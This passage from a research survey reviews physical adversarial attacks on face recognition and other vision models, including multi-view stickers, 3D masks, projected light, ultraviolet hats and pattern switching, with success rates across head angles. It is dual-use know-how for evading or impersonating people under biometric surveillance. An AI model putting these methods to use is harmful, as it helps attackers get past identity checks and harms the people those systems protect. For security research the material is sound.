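The clearest current test of optimising over an explicit list of viewpoints is *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026), which attacks image classifiers with projected light. The researchers did not test face recognition. They placed an object in front of a projector, photographed it from 18 positions under several projected images, and used the photographs to simulate how projected light would look from each position. They then optimised a single projection for its average effect over all 18 viewpoints and three classifiers, while keeping the visible change small. They projected the result onto the real object and photographed it from 20 new, randomly sampled positions.

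In a separate experiment on three scenes, they varied the number of viewpoints used to make the projection. Each figure below is the share of classifier decisions that gave the result the attackers wanted, across the 20 new viewpoints, three classifiers and three limits on visible change.

| Viewpoints used to make the pattern | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
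| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The spectacle-frame trials lacked this comparison, which strongly favours optimising for many viewpoints. The second column is more convincing because a steep angle alone can cause a wrong label but is much less likely to produce the label the attackers chose. Success on that measure was still rising at 18 viewpoints, so using more viewpoints might have worked better. The colour change also grew slightly as the researchers added viewpoints, as Athalye and colleagues would have predicted, and this may account for a small part of the gain.

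The main experiment used five other scenes and produced lower figures. The projection caused a wrong label in 74.9% of decisions and the chosen one in 32.0%. An older method that models only a single view reached 58.3% and 7.2% with a separate projection for each classifier. Han and colleagues' own method also did worse with separate projections, at 67.1% and 21.8%, than with the shared one. Having to fool three classifiers at once seems to have made the projection more effective, perhaps because it stopped the computation from relying on the quirks of one model.

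The test positions covered a wide range of angles but a narrow range of distances. For one object, an envelope, they ran from 57 degrees on the left to 47 degrees on the right, but the camera was always between 63 and 75 centimetres away. The success tables pool all the viewpoints, so they could hide angles at which the attack usually fails. The attack produced the chosen label only 32% of the time, even in a laboratory where the attackers controlled the projector and the scene.

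For faces, the most serious limitation is that the object has to keep still. Han and colleagues moved only the camera, and they report that even a slight movement of the object can misalign the projection and that they often had to start again as a result. A sticker moves with the skin, so it makes little difference to the geometry whether the head turns or the camera moves around it. But when the head turns in front of a fixed projector, the light falls on a different part of the face, and the camera receives an image that none of the 18 viewpoints included.

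## Attaching a pattern to a three-dimensional head

When the head turns, a sticker looks different on camera even if it stays in place on the skin, and the attacker has to predict this change before printing the sticker. Wang and colleagues' formula for placing a pattern p on a photograph omits this step, so p must already have the shape, size and brightness that the camera will record.

A fuller version replaces p with R(p, v), the image that rendering software draws of the pattern under viewing conditions v. To improve the pattern, the attacker has to know how a small change in it would alter the score:

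change in score per change in pattern = (change in score per change in image) × (change in image per change in pattern)

With white-box access, the attacker can use the recognition network to calculate the first factor, which is how much the network's output changes with each pixel. The second comes from a differentiable renderer, software that draws a 3D scene and calculates how much each pixel changes with the pattern. Suppose 70% of a pixel on a turned cheek shows a dark stripe, 30% shows the pale stripe beside it, and the cheek receives half the full light. Brightening the dark stripe by 10 units then brightens the pixel by 10 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.5 units. If the renderer draws the cheek slightly out of place, it links the pixel to the wrong stripe, and the attacker optimizes the pattern for an image that differs from what a camera would record.

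Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed the main methods for fitting patterns to faces. The methods' success rates are out of date because they describe older recognition models, but work from 2026 uses the same basic geometry with more detailed head models.

### Bending a flat sticker

Komkov and Petiushko used one of the simplest models for their hat sticker. They treated the front of the hat as a sheet bent along the curve z = ax², where x is the horizontal distance from the middle of the sticker, z is the depth and a sets how sharply the sheet bends. Paper bends without stretching, so a point at distance s from the middle of the flat sticker has to end up at distance s along the curve:

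s = ∫₀^x′ √(1 + 4a²u²) du

Here x′ is the point's new horizontal position. The formula printed in their paper swaps the two positions, perhaps because image-warping software usually works backwards from the finished picture to the original.

An example with invented numbers shows why the bend matters. A sticker reaches 1 unit to either side of its middle, and a = 0.5. The table gives the width of each half as a distant camera would see it.

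| Head position | Part of the sticker | Flat model | Bent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | Either half | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Turned 30° | Half that turns to face the camera | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Turned 30° | Half that turns away | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The flat model is wrong by about a tenth when the head is seen from the front. When the head turns 30 degrees, the model shows both halves of the sticker as equally wide, although one half of the bent sticker appears much wider than the other. An attacker who used the flat model would therefore make the largest errors at the angles where the pattern is already least effective.

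Komkov and Petiushko also tilted the bent sticker to match the slope of the hat. To find the right bend, tilt and position, they photographed each wearer with a blank white sticker on the hat. They couldn't measure these values exactly, so they varied them slightly throughout the computation.

They pasted the simulated sticker onto a large photograph of the face, then shrank the result to the small crop that ArcFace takes. Shrinking mixes the colours at the sticker's edges with those around it, so pasting the sticker directly onto the small crop would have left its edges cleaner than in a real photograph.

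Komkov and Petiushko computed every sticker from photographs of a wearer facing the camera. The small random changes in the simulation accounted for errors in the sticker's bend and tilt, but not for a turned head. Four of the wearers later leaned and turned, which tested the stickers outside the simulated conditions. Komkov and Petiushko expected better projection and rendering, together with a larger sticker, to strengthen the attack.

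The front of a hat is also smoother than a face. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) argues that the parabolic bend is too simple to reproduce how a real face deforms a patch. It proposes using a 3D face simulator instead, which lets researchers control the physical conditions and stitch the patch into the surface of the face.

### A chart of the face

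A UV map is a flat map of a curved surface, like an atlas page showing part of the globe. U and V are the map's two coordinates. On a UV map of a face, the tip of the nose has the same coordinates in every photograph, whichever way the person is facing. An attacker can therefore draw the pattern once on the map and use software to work out where each part of it appears in a particular photograph.

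Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, used such a chart to design a pattern for fabric face masks. Their software located the facial landmarks in a photograph and used them to place the mask roughly on the face. A reconstruction network then estimated the three-dimensional position of each point on the face, which let the software transfer the face and mask to the chart. There, it shifted and rotated the mask slightly at random and varied its contrast, brightness and noise. It then combined the mask with the face and converted the result back into an ordinary picture. Every step is differentiable, so the software could use the recognition network's score to adjust the mask's colours.

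With this method, the head poses come from the photographs. Zolfi and colleagues used 500 photographs of 100 people and searched for a single pattern to lower the average similarity between each masked face and that person's own embedding. The average covered different faces as well as different views, and anyone could wear the resulting mask. The drawback is that strongly turned heads contribute little to the average if few photographs show them.

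Zolfi and colleagues also had to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering half the face. In a digital test with an ArcFace model, an ordinary blue mask alone lowered the average similarity from 0.73 to 0.40. They therefore compared their printed mask with several others in a simulated surveillance setting. The system identified 3.34% of participants who wore the adversarial mask and at least 83.34% of those who wore any of the others. This shows that the pattern mattered, but not how much the UV map contributed, because they did not print a version designed with a simpler warp.

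FaceAdv, the sticker system in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, also starts by reconstructing the face. A network estimates the face's shape, the lighting and the camera's position from a single photograph. The researchers wanted to place three differently shaped stickers around the eyebrows and nose. They argued that an earlier spectacle-frame attack treated the pattern as rigid and could not handle a wearer facing away from the camera, and that the hat-sticker method could not handle varied shapes.

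The first version of the method drew the stickers onto the reconstructed skin and rendered the whole face. The rendering lost details such as wrinkles, which made the recognition score unreliable. Suppose Anna's photograph scores 0.9 against her enrolled picture, but a smoothed rendering of it scores only 0.6. If the stickers lower the rendering's score to 0.3, the attacker can't tell how far they would lower the score of the real photograph. The error is especially misleading in an evasion attack, because losing detail lowers the score just as a successful attack would.

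FaceAdv therefore renders only the stickers and leaves the skin, hair and background as photographed. The software bends the stickers to the estimated shape of the face, shades them under the estimated light and lays them over the original photograph. The researchers also shifted, rotated and resized the stickers at random to allow for mistakes when someone puts them on. As with the fabric mask, variation in head pose came from several photographs they took under different conditions.

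Laying the stickers over a photograph preserves the face's detail but limits the simulation to photographed views. A fully rendered head can turn to any angle, but its skin is less realistic. The better choice depends on whether the attacker has more trouble obtaining enough poses or keeping the face recognisable.

### Changing shape as well as colour

The methods described so far change only the colours of the pattern. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also changed its shape. Their method, AT3D, computes both the relief and the colours of solid pieces that cover part of the face, such as the area around the eyes and nose.

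The obvious way to attach a pattern to a three-dimensional head is to represent the face as a mesh, a net of small triangles, and adjust every corner separately. Each corner has three coordinates and three colour values, so a mesh with 5,000 corners has 30,000 numbers to adjust. Yang and colleagues found that with this much freedom, the surface could pass through itself or produce stray points, and the result tended to overfit to the model used to make it and fail to fool others.

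They searched instead through the settings of a 3D morphable model, a statistical model of how human faces vary. It describes a face as an average plus weighted variations:

S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β

T = T̄ + B_tex τ

S contains the positions of the mesh corners and T their colours, while S̄ and T̄ are the averages over many faces. Each column of B_id is one way faces differ in shape, and α sets how much of each to add. B_exp and β do the same for expression, and B_tex and τ for colouring. The lists α, β and τ have 80, 64 and 80 entries, so the search adjusts 224 numbers instead of tens of thousands. Changing one of them moves or recolours many points together, which keeps the surface close to a plausible face.

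The table shows the results of digital impersonation tests on pairs of different people, with patterns around the eyes. Yang and colleagues designed each pattern to attack ArcFace, then tested it on ArcFace and three other models. Each figure is the share of pairs that the model wrongly matched.

| What the search changes | ArcFace | MobileFace | CosFace | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern, with EOT | 99.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
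| Mesh corners and colours directly | 63.3% | 46.0% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Face-model settings, shape only | 77.8% | 57.8% | 53.0% | 47.8% |
| Face-model settings, colour only | 86.5% | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| Face-model settings, shape and colour | 96.5% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |

The flat pattern worked best against ArcFace itself, but the combination of shape and colour transferred much better. The combination also beat shape alone and colour alone in all but one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons across three regions of the face. Adjusting the mesh directly transferred about as badly as the flat pattern, so using three dimensions did not by itself make an attack transfer well.

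The comparison with flat patterns is not entirely even. The flat patterns had to stay within a fixed limit on colour change, while the search through the face model started from the victim's own shape and colouring, fitted to the attacker's pose. In a separate test with patterns made against ResNet50, starting there instead of from random noise raised the success rate against ArcFace from 48.3% to 86.3%. Part of the attack's strength may therefore come from copying the victim's features, as an ordinary disguise would.

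Yang and colleagues then printed pieces for 50 pairs of wearers and victims. The pieces raised the average similarity to the victim by 50 to 76 points on a 100-point scale, on three recognition services whose internals the team did not know. Wang and colleagues say AT3D is more effective across viewing angles, although the main experiments did not vary the angle systematically. The results support the claim that the attack transfers between models, but its expected benefit for turned heads is still inferred from the geometry.

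### Tests from new angles

Two papers from 2026 measured the effect of viewpoint more directly, though neither attacked a face recognition system. In *3D FaceShell*, Bondurant, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to protect people who share a 3D avatar of their head. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, can guess attributes such as age and ethnicity from any rendered view of the avatar. Altering a photograph protects only one view, so Bondurant and colleagues altered the avatar itself.

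They built 100 avatars of celebrities from small coloured blobs, the representation Yuan and Zhang used for real scenes. They then added a thin shell of blobs around each face and changed only the colour and opacity of the shell. The goal was to make the models output false attributes while keeping the face recognisable, whereas an evasion pattern aims to prevent recognition.

Four settings define each virtual camera. Azimuth is its angle around the head, elevation is its angle above or below the face, radius is its distance from the head, and field of view is the angle the lens covers. Changes in azimuth and elevation correspond geometrically to yaw and pitch, but they do not reproduce the change in lighting. Shadows shift on a person's face when they turn under a ceiling lamp, but not when a camera moves around a still head.

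Bondurant and colleagues computed the shell for five views: from the front and from 15 degrees to the left, right, above and below. They tested it on a held-out view from 15 degrees to the right and 15 degrees above, and compared it with a shell computed only for the front view. The table gives the share of answers that contained the intended false attribute.

| Model | Five-view shell, the views used to make it | Five-view shell, held-out view | Front-only shell, held-out view |
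|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3 | 46.8% | 36.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.3% | 23.6% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-OV | 56.0% | 41.1% | 26.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 26.2% | 23.3% | 17.1% |

Using five views helped with every model. The shell was still less effective at the new view, even though the camera there was only about 21 degrees from frontal. That view combines two turns that the computation had covered only separately, so it lies slightly outside the original range. Random cropping, colour changes and noise during the computation mattered at least as much as the extra views. Without these random changes, the success rate on VideoLLaMA3 across all six views fell from 45.0% to 17.6%.

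These tests did not measure the effect of distance, because the radius and field of view never changed. They also used only rendered images, so they did not test whether the shell still works after printing or through a real camera.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat pattern with a solid object over a much wider range of angles. The target was a simulated robot gripper with a camera on its wrist, trained to reach for a soup can. The researchers used the same software to compute colours for a mustard bottle and a pattern for the top of a thin box, each meant to draw the gripper away from the can and towards that object. The table gives the share of attempts in which the gripper went to the bottle or the box.

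| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Solid object |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 20° to 30° | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 40° to 50° | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 60° to 70° | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70° to 90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The flat patch was nearly as effective as the bottle when the camera faced them, but it lost its effect much faster as the angle grew. Lee and colleagues attribute this to foreshortening, since the patch's visible area shrinks when seen from the side while the bottle's stays large. The bottle still lost more than half of its effect at the widest angles.

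The bottle is coloured on all sides, like the turtle that Athalye and colleagues printed, which makes it an easier case than anything worn on a face. A forehead sticker is closer to the flat patch, and a fabric mask or a piece over the nose and eyes is somewhere between the patch and the bottle.

Lee and colleagues also found that the result depended on the order in which the computation used views from different distances. Starting with distant views, which show only coarse shapes, and then adding closer ones drew the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of attempts on average. Mixing all distances from the start gave 73.7%, and starting with the close views gave 67.0%.

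Like FaceAdv, Lee and colleagues' software rendered only the adversarial part with a differentiable renderer and pasted it into a picture from another source, in this case a standard robot simulator. They then printed patterns for a cube and a cylinder and tested each with a real robot in two settings, with 30 trials per combination. Success rates were between 72% and 76% in simulation, but between 50% and 73% with the real objects. They attribute the difference to lighting, shadows and print quality.

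### Hair, expression, fit and reflections

Hair is the most obvious complication that a real face has and a box or a bottle doesn't. FaceAdv and AT3D both lay the rendered pattern over a photograph, so a sticker on the forehead covers the wearer's fringe, whereas on a real head the fringe would hang over the sticker. The robot trials give a rough idea of how much such obstructions weaken an attack. When other things hid 40% to 70% of the adversarial object, it attracted the robot in 43% of trials in one setting and 37% in the other, compared with at least 60% and 50% when nothing was in the way.

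Facial expressions are hard to simulate. A morphable model can produce a smile, but it moves the pattern with the skin as if the two were one material. A paper sticker wrinkles or lifts at the edges when the skin stretches, and a solid piece keeps its shape while the face moves. 3D FaceShell avoids the problem by using static avatars, and Bondurant and colleagues leave moving ones to later work.

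Random shifts and rotations during the computation can partly account for a loose fit. They represent a sticker placed slightly too high or a mask worn slightly crooked, but not a gap between the pattern and the skin. Such a gap may be invisible from the front, but it moves the edge of the pattern in a side view. Zolfi and colleagues did not model how fabric distorts separately because they expected a mask to keep its shape on the face. That is plausible for a well-fitted mask on someone standing still, but it is less plausible for a mask that slips when its wearer talks.

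Reflections change with both the viewpoint and the light. AT3D describes the lighting with nine numbers and FaceAdv with 27, which is enough to model soft light from different sides on a matt surface. Glossy paper or plastic can also reflect a lamp as a small bright spot, which covers part of the pattern and moves across it as the head turns. Light that changes during an attempt causes similar problems. Lee and colleagues' object attracted the robot in about half of trials under steady dim or bright light, but in 37% and 33% of trials in the two settings when they projected changing light from a monitor onto the scene.

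## The case for different patterns at different viewpoints

A printed sticker can't change once it is on the face, so its maker has to use one image that works tolerably well from every angle. An attacker may do better by changing the pattern as the head turns, or by placing several light sources around the head so that each camera sees different ones. It is easy to prove that these methods could help, but much less certain that they do help on faces, because the most direct test of switching patterns used a parked car.

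### What a single pattern gives up

Let L_v(p) be the loss of pattern p at viewpoint v, where a lower loss means a more successful attack. Then

min over p of Σ_v L_v(p)  ≥  Σ_v min over p of L_v(p)

The left side is the lowest total loss that one pattern can reach across all viewpoints, and the right side is the total when the attacker picks the best pattern for each viewpoint. The left side can't be smaller, because no pattern has a lower loss at a viewpoint than the best pattern for that viewpoint. The two sides are equal only if a single pattern is the best choice at every viewpoint.

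Suppose Anna wants to pass for Ben both when she faces the camera and when she turns her head. The table gives invented losses on the scale that Zheng and colleagues use, where a similarity threshold of 0.35 corresponds to a loss of 0.325.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the frontal view | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Made for the turned view | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
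| Best single compromise | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Switching between the first two | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Switching patterns gets Anna accepted in both positions if she always shows the right one, while the compromise gets her accepted only when she faces the camera. When she shows the wrong pattern, her loss is 0.55 or 0.60, far worse than with the compromise. If she spends equal time in both positions and shows the wrong pattern a fraction e of the time, her average loss is 0.175 + 0.4e. That exceeds the compromise's average of 0.32 once e passes about 36%.

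The inequality also does not determine how much an attacker gains by switching patterns. The attacker can gain less if one pattern already works from most positions, as *VIPA*'s projection did when any wrong label counted as a success.

### Switching screens on a car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) tested pattern switching in an underground car park. They fixed one flat screen to the back of a car and another to its left side, then filmed the car from four metres away while walking around it. They wanted YOLOv2, an outdated version of the YOLO detector, to miss the car or label it as something else, and measured success as the share of video frames in which it did.

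To make the patterns, Hoory and colleagues marked the corners of the screens in 471 frames of training video so that software could paste trial patterns into place. They first computed one set of patterns for the whole range of angles. Then they divided the range into two parts, computed a set for each, and kept dividing until the results got worse. They switched the patterns by hand during the experiment, whereas a finished system would need a sensor to locate the camera.

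The table shows the results for a 45-degree range behind the car, with both screens in use. Each column shows the results for one of three goals that the software could optimize for when computing the patterns.

| Parts of the range, each with its own patterns | Make the detector see no object | Lower the score for "car" | Both goals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
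| 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

Switching between two sets raised the best result from 74% to 81%. The gain is small, and picking the best of twelve results probably exaggerates it. With the combined goal, switching made the attack less effective. On the left side of the car, a single set succeeded in 90% of frames, while two sets succeeded in only 12%.

An attacker with two sets can always show the same patterns in both and do as well as before, so these losses must come from how the team computed or displayed the patterns, not from the principle itself. Each division may have left fewer training frames for each set, causing the patterns to fit those frames too closely and work poorly on new video.

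Adding the second screen made a much bigger difference than switching. With the combined goal and no switching, the attack succeeded in 43% of frames with one screen on the back and in 74% with two screens. When the team tried switching with only the back screen, the attack almost always failed once the sides of the car came into view. Switching can improve a pattern that the camera sees, but it can't help when the screen faces away or when the camera sees enough of the rest of the car.

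In their final test, Hoory and colleagues combined the best settings for the back and the side and reached an 80% success rate over a quarter circle. In some of the successful frames, the detector labelled the car as a bus or a truck. They then made patterns meant to prevent any vehicle label, and these succeeded in 72% of frames.

### Ultraviolet emitters on a hat

*Omni-Angle Assault* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of several sources to faces. Its attack, UVHat, uses ultraviolet emitters mounted on a hat. People can't see ultraviolet light but a camera may record it, so a wearer can look normal to bystanders while the recognition software receives an altered image. The paper's plain-language summary describes the goal as avoiding recognition, which makes this an evasion attack.

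The researchers had to predict how the camera would record light from emitters in different places. They simulated the light sources with video interpolation, which generates new frames between recorded ones and so presumably reduced the number of arrangements they had to film. They also modelled the emitters' positions on a curved surface representing the head. Unlike emitters on a flat surface, these face different directions, so when the head turns, some turn towards the camera and others turn away.

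Because UVHat is a black-box attack, they chose its settings with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward based on how well each one works, and gradually learns to prefer those with higher rewards. The search covered the camera's distance and the emitters' power and wavelength, among other factors. The best settings may therefore differ with distance, so a hat tuned for a doorway might work less well across a hall.

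Yuan and colleagues report that UVHat substantially raised the success rate against black-box systems and worked from multiple angles. This is the most relevant result for a moving head, because the wearer carries the light sources and doesn't need to know where the camera is. However, they did not test switching patterns between viewpoints. As long as the emitters keep the same settings, the hat produces a single pattern spread over a large surface, like the colouring on Athalye and colleagues' turtle.

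Such a pattern can still avoid most of the compromise. If the emitters on the left affect only cameras on the left, and those on the right only cameras on the right, the attacker can tune each group without disturbing the other, and the two sides of the inequality become equal. In practice, a camera in front may record light from both groups, so a setting that works well from one side can weaken the attack from the front. A success rate for each angle would show how well the hat works despite this overlap. Showing that different emitters serve different angles would also require turning off one group and finding that the attack weakened mainly on that side.

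The idea of a light-emitting hat is older than UVHat. *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light* (2020) describes a planned hat with infrared lamps, which the researchers dropped in favour of visible light after problems in testing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, point out that a camera filter can easily remove infrared light. A filter that blocks ultraviolet light should weaken UVHat in the same way.

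### Projected light on a moving face

A projector seems well suited to switching patterns, since it can show a new one in a fraction of a second. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) used a projector on 50 volunteers but projected a single fixed pattern in each attempt. They first matched facial landmarks between the camera's view and the projector's, and corrected for the way the two devices change colours.

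To prepare for movement, they simulated shifts of up to 40 pixels in each direction, in-plane rotations (roll) of up to 60 degrees either way, and changes of size from half to double. A sticker would hardly need the rotations, because it tilts with the head and alignment removes the roll. Projected light does need them, because it stays fixed when the head tilts, so straightening the face leaves the pattern tilted. None of these changes reproduced yaw or pitch.

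Where EOT averages the losses, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the pictures first:

x_avg = w₀x + w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + …

Here x is the attacker's photograph, each T is a way of moving or resizing it, and the weights w add up to 1. The software then computes a pattern that works on both the blended picture and the original. This takes much less calculation, but blending several head positions produces a blurred face that no camera would record. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and accepted it for speed.

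The volunteers then moved their heads naturally for about 30 seconds under fixed room lighting. The table gives the number of successful attempts. Nguyen and colleagues used FaceNet to make the patterns for the commercial system, without access to that system's internals.

| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for one particular celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
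| Avoid recognition | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These results are dated, since FaceNet and SphereFace are old models. They are also weak evidence about the effect of head angle, because an impersonation attempt counted as a success if any single image passed the threshold. If a pattern had a 5% chance of working in each of 30 independent images, it would succeed at least once in 79% of attempts. An attacker would have the same advantage at a door that opens after one match, but the result doesn't show that the pattern kept working as the head turned. The counting rule for evasion is unclear. The only rule that Nguyen and colleagues state requires a score above the threshold, which for evasion would mean that the system had recognised the person.

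The causes of failure they listed included extreme head poses, poor focus, strong room light, and light that covered too much of the face for the software to detect it. They left a systematic test of pose and lighting to later work.

Recent projector attacks have concentrated on making the projected colours more accurate. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) computes a three-dimensional texture for the face and simulates how projected light mixes with natural light and reflects from skin. It also simulates the camera's image processing. The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) describes a reflection model that combines the spectra of the projector and sunlight with a reflectance curve for Asian skin. An attack on someone with different skin, or under indoor lamps, would need other curves.

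To allow for imperfect aim, Liu and colleagues moved and rotated the projection at random during the computation. They report that calibration problems were negligible in 50 physical tests, but this result concerns only the aiming of the light and doesn't show how well the attack works at different head angles. They present the projector's ability to change its picture as a way to switch quickly between victims, whereas a printed mask would have to be remade for each one. In principle, the projector could also change its picture to follow a turning head.

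Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also set out to overcome the limits of earlier projector attacks in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*. They report that similarity scores fell by only 14% on average between the digital and physical versions of their attack. Even that drop can matter near the threshold, since it would lower a digital score of 0.40 to 0.344, just too low for a system that requires 0.35.

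*Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* describes an attack on systems that measure the shape of a face by shining a known light pattern onto it. The attack's loss includes a term that favours patterns that still work when the head moves unpredictably. This again uses one pattern for many poses. The measured evidence for switching patterns by viewpoint still comes mainly from Hoory and colleagues' work on a car, and there is almost no direct evidence that switching works better on a face.

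### Attacks that avoid the moving surface

A head turn matters less if the pattern forms in the camera instead of on the head. Fang and colleagues made LED room lamps flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the rows recorded while the lamp is on come out brighter than those recorded while it is off, which leaves stripes across the picture. Because the camera creates the stripes, they keep their direction in the picture when the person turns.

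Fang and colleagues report 100% success in "dodging" against three recognition models, including ArcFace. They use the word unusually, to mean that the system matches the attacker to a legitimate user when both photographs contain stripes. They also assume that the attacker controlled the lamps when the system enrolled that user. The figure therefore isn't an evasion rate against an ordinary enrolled photograph.

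*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, describes an attack called Agile that sends an adjustable infrared laser straight into the camera's sensor. The attacker can use it to stop the system from working, evade recognition or impersonate someone. The attacker has to aim at a camera instead of following a face, which is easier if the camera is fixed and the attacker knows where it is.

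In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) put a sheet of angled glass between the camera and the attacker's face to reflect a second face from a tablet into the camera's image. They report high impersonation success rates and note that an attacker could adjust the reflection in real time. But they used photographs on a laptop screen instead of living people, and carefully overlapped the two faces. If a living attacker turned, the two faces would no longer line up unless the face on the tablet turned too, which would require the same tracking as any other switching attack.

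### Tracking, delay and competing light

Tracking becomes harder as the attacker divides the angles into smaller ranges. Suppose a system stores one pattern for every 15 degrees of yaw and takes a tenth of a second to estimate the head's position and change the display. A wearer who turns at 60 degrees a second crosses each range in a quarter of a second, so the display shows the previous pattern for 40% of the turn. With ranges of 5 degrees, the wearer crosses each one in less than a tenth of a second, so the display always shows a pattern for an earlier range during the turn. A neighbouring range's pattern is probably less harmful than the badly wrong pattern in Anna's example, and a wearer who holds still avoids the delay.

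The attacker also needs to know where the camera is, because the same head position gives a different view to each camera. To fool two cameras on opposite sides of a corridor, the attacker needs a different pattern for each at the same moment. A single screen or projector can show only one, so that pattern again has to be a compromise. Sources spread around the head, as on UVHat, can affect both cameras at once.

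Room light is a particular problem for projectors. If the room puts 100 units of light on the face and the projector adds 50 in the bright parts of the pattern, those parts are 50% brighter than the rest. If the room light rises to 500 units, they are only 10% brighter. A printed pattern doesn't fade this way, because its light and dark areas both reflect more as the room gets brighter. Reflected images fade too. The glass in Fitzsimmons and Czajka's set-up reflected about 9% of the tablet's light and let through about 91% of the light from the face. The tablet's picture would have to be about ten times as bright as the face to contribute equally, which is harder in a brighter room.

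The equipment can also give the attacker away. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks that attach or project visible patterns because they look suspicious. Rapidly switching between images can partly hide projected light. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that alternates a pattern with a second image more than 25 times a second, so people see a blend of the two while the camera can still capture the pattern. This switching does not adapt the pattern to the viewpoint, and Fang and colleagues consider the projection equipment difficult to use outside a laboratory.

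## How far attacks hold up when the head turns

The volunteers in Nguyen and colleagues' projector tests moved their heads naturally, so it is unclear how far they turned. Researchers reported the angles in degrees for the four attacks in the table below, which covers only tests on real people and runs from the narrowest range of angles to the widest. Two of the attacks are the PadvFace and FaceAdv stickers from earlier sections. The other two are the spectacle frames that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018, journal version 2019) and Face3DAdv, a spectacle pattern from *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*.

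| Attack | Year | Angles | People | Model | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadvFace | 2021 | 5° yaw, 2° pitch either way | 10 | ArcFace | Mean similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.31 | Mean similarity rose from 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Spectacle frames | 2018 | About 17° yaw, 13° pitch | 3 | Four small networks | 97% of frames | 68% of frames |
| Face3DAdv | 2022 | Up to 15° yaw or pitch | 5 | CosFace | Simulation only | 69% of images (yaw), 65% (pitch) |
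| FaceAdv | 2020 | 20° yaw or pitch either way | 10 | ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet | 75% to 100% | 0% to 46% |

The order of the second and third rows is uncertain. Sharif and colleagues write that the head poses "covered" 17 degrees of yaw, which may mean the total range from left to right, that is, less than 9 degrees to either side.

All four studies date from before 2025. Later researchers have tested wider angles, but the 2026 experiments in earlier sections used everyday objects, a robot or rendered avatars, and none of them attacked face recognition. Yuan and colleagues attacked it in 2025 with UVHat, which they report works from multiple angles.

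### Within a few degrees of the front

Zheng and colleagues wanted a test that others could repeat exactly. People turn their heads by a different amount each time they are asked, so the researchers kept the wearer still and moved the camera up, down, left and right on a cross-shaped rail 50 centimetres from the face. For each sticker they filmed six videos with different light levels and expressions and kept about 35 frames from each. They also filmed six videos of each person without a sticker. Altogether they evaluated 5,880 images, compared with 128 in Komkov and Petiushko's test of the hat sticker.

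The average similarities in the table come from videos with a neutral expression and normal light. In the same test, Komkov and Petiushko's method lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photograph to 0.38 and raised their similarity to the victim to 0.24, so PadvFace did better at both. But PadvFace differs from that method mainly in its colour correction and curriculum, neither of which deals specifically with head pose.

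The camera barely moved in this test. At 50 centimetres, a 5-degree change takes about 4.4 centimetres of travel, and foreshortening narrows a flat pattern by only 0.4%. The test shows that a sticker can still work through the small movements of someone facing a door camera, but it doesn't test a turned head. The lamp and the head also stayed in place, so the shadows on the face did not shift.

Sharif and colleagues took 45 photographs of each of three people moving their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle, and used the photographs to compute the colours of the spectacle frames. The wearers then repeated the movements in the printed frames, and the team kept about 75 video frames from each attempt. They attacked two types of network, VGG and OpenFace, each in one version trained to recognise 10 people and another trained to recognise 143.

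Evasion worked in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the team's 2016 method. The survey mentioned earlier reports this as a 45% improvement, which is the relative gain rather than the difference in percentage points. The survey's pose ranges also match the paper, but Sharif and colleagues measured them in the photographs used to make the patterns, not in the test videos.

The average impersonation success rate of 68% probably overstates how well an attacker could impersonate one particular person. Success ranged from 3% to 100% of frames, depending on the wearer and the network. When an attempt failed, the team picked another victim at random and tried again. They did this in eight of the twelve cases, once going through four victims, and the average covers only the final victims.

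They also used a logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how each degree of movement affected the odds of success (the number of successes divided by the number of failures). For the VGG networks, each degree of yaw or pitch away from the front multiplied the odds by 0.94. At 10 degrees the odds are therefore

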